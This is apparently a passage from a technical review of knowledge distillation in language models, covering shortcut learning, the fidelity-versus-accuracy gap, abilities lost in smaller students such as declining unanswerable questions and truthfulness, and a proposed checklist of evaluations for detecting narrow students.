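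The method also misses any shortcut that remains after the rewriting. If the teacher relies on the same cue in every version of an example, its answers agree and the example keeps its full weight. The accompanying theorem excludes this case by assuming that the misleading part of the teacher's prediction averages to zero across versions.

Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the drop of about 20 points or more on SQuAD-v2 occurred because the rewriting shifted the training data away from the original task. The students may also have learned to always give an answer. About half of the SQuAD-v2 test questions have no answer in the passage, so a student that always answers can't score much above 50. If so, part of the students' gain on the other tests comes from answering more often. The results tables omit the teachers' scores, so they don't show how much of a teacher's robustness a student inherits.

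### A higher score and a closer match

A student can improve without becoming more like its teacher. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen2.5 and Llama models into smaller ones and tested the students on 19 tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation raised the average mathematics score of the smallest Qwen student (0.5 billion parameters) by 10.4 points, but raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter student by only 0.2.

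Agreement and fidelity both measure a student's similarity to its teacher. Agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same final answer. Fidelity is the overlap between the word sequences in their written reasoning, measured with BLEU, a score used to evaluate translation software. Across teacher-student pairs, fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the student's score on GSM8K. Agreement was negatively correlated with the student's scores on all six mathematics tests, significantly on two of them.

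BLEU penalises a correct solution worded differently from the teacher's, so low fidelity does not necessarily mean worse reasoning. The correlations also pool students and teachers of several sizes. Still, accuracy alone is a poor measure of similarity. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may both be right on only 60 and disagree on the other 40.

The teacher's signal still mattered. When Ramesh and colleagues added a lot of random noise to a 3-billion-parameter teacher's outputs, the smallest student's mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. Whether a closer match helps depends on the teacher. In Stanton and colleagues' image experiments, matching the teacher more closely could lower the student's accuracy when the two were the same size, but improved it when the teacher was a much more accurate combination of several networks.

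Disagreement with the teacher is therefore a sign of a narrow student only when the student answers incorrectly where the teacher answers correctly, on inputs that matter in practice.

### What headline scores leave out

Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that distillation preserves only what developers observe and train on. A student can score about as well as its teacher on a main test without keeping the abilities that made the teacher's score trustworthy. For example, if the teacher declines to answer when it lacks evidence and the student guesses, the difference won't appear on a test that contains only answerable questions. Papers usually report similar scores on a main test, and readers infer from them that the student has kept those abilities.

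The paper defines the loss of an ability $c$ as

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_c}\left[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x)\big)\right].$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the teacher and student, $Q_c$ is a set of inputs on which the ability matters, $\phi_c$ is an observable property of a model's response, and $d_c$ measures the difference between the two models on that property. For the ability to decline, $Q_c$ could be a set of unanswerable questions and $\phi_c$ whether the model answers. If the teacher answers 10% of them and the student answers 60%, then $\Delta_c$ is 0.5, even if their main scores are equal.

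Wang cites a study of distilled programming models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between students and teachers, which accuracy tests had missed. Wang's paper recommends that developers publish a short "Distillation Loss Statement" naming the intended use, the abilities that matter for it, the losses they found and those they did not measure. Some differences will be improvements, since a student need not copy its teacher's bias or overconfidence. The proposal sets no thresholds, and developers can still leave out an ability that nobody thought of.

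The main scores often don't measure truthfulness or ethical judgement. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, describe how a student can get worse at both while keeping its perplexity or task accuracy. They suggest that the distillation text may contain few relevant examples, and that a small student favours the patterns it sees most. Their experiments don't isolate either cause.

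One repair is designed for students whose original distillation data is unavailable. It trains the student on pairs of good and bad answers while penalising changes to its weights and to its predictions on a substitute dataset. In GPT-2 students with 120 to 760 million parameters, it improved a measure of preference for good answers by 5.3% to 8.6% for ethics and 1.6% to 4.8% for truthfulness, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. These models are small and old. The repair also has a coverage problem, because the penalty on predictions protects only behaviour that the substitute dataset elicits.

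### Measurements that would reveal a narrow student

A developer needs scores for the teacher, the finished student and the student's starting model. Without the starting model, Qwen3-8B's 99.3% match would have looked like a complete success. The following measurements cover the main ways in which a student can be narrow:

- Transfer by subject. For each subject, compute the share of the teacher's improvement that reached the student. A value near 1 in the training subject and near 0 or below elsewhere indicates input narrowness. If the teacher and the starting model have similar scores, the ratio is unstable and the plain difference is more useful.
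- Distance from the training prompts. Include problems that are harder than those in training, problems in another language, and tasks that combine two trained skills.
- Changed rules. Keep the task but change the instructions so that the correct answer changes too, then score each response under both the new and the old rules, as in Lin and colleagues' fake-environment test.
- Shortcuts and missing answers. Use inputs on which the obvious cue is misleading, and questions that have no answer. Report how often each model answers anyway.
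- Divergence on unrelated text. Measure the KL divergence between student and teacher on a fixed set of texts from outside the training subject, before and after distillation. If it rises while the training loss falls, the student is matching its teacher only locally.
- Variety. Sample at least 16 answers per prompt from each model at the same temperature. Plot pass@k for problems with checkable answers, and count distinct methods or ideas for open-ended requests.
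- Unrelated decisions. Test honesty, harmful requests and choices that put people at risk, even if the student trained only on mathematics or science.

The tests must be large enough to detect a loss. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points on a 30-problem competition and 3.5 points on 200 questions. To detect a five-point drop in one subject reliably, a developer would need well over a thousand separate questions, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones.
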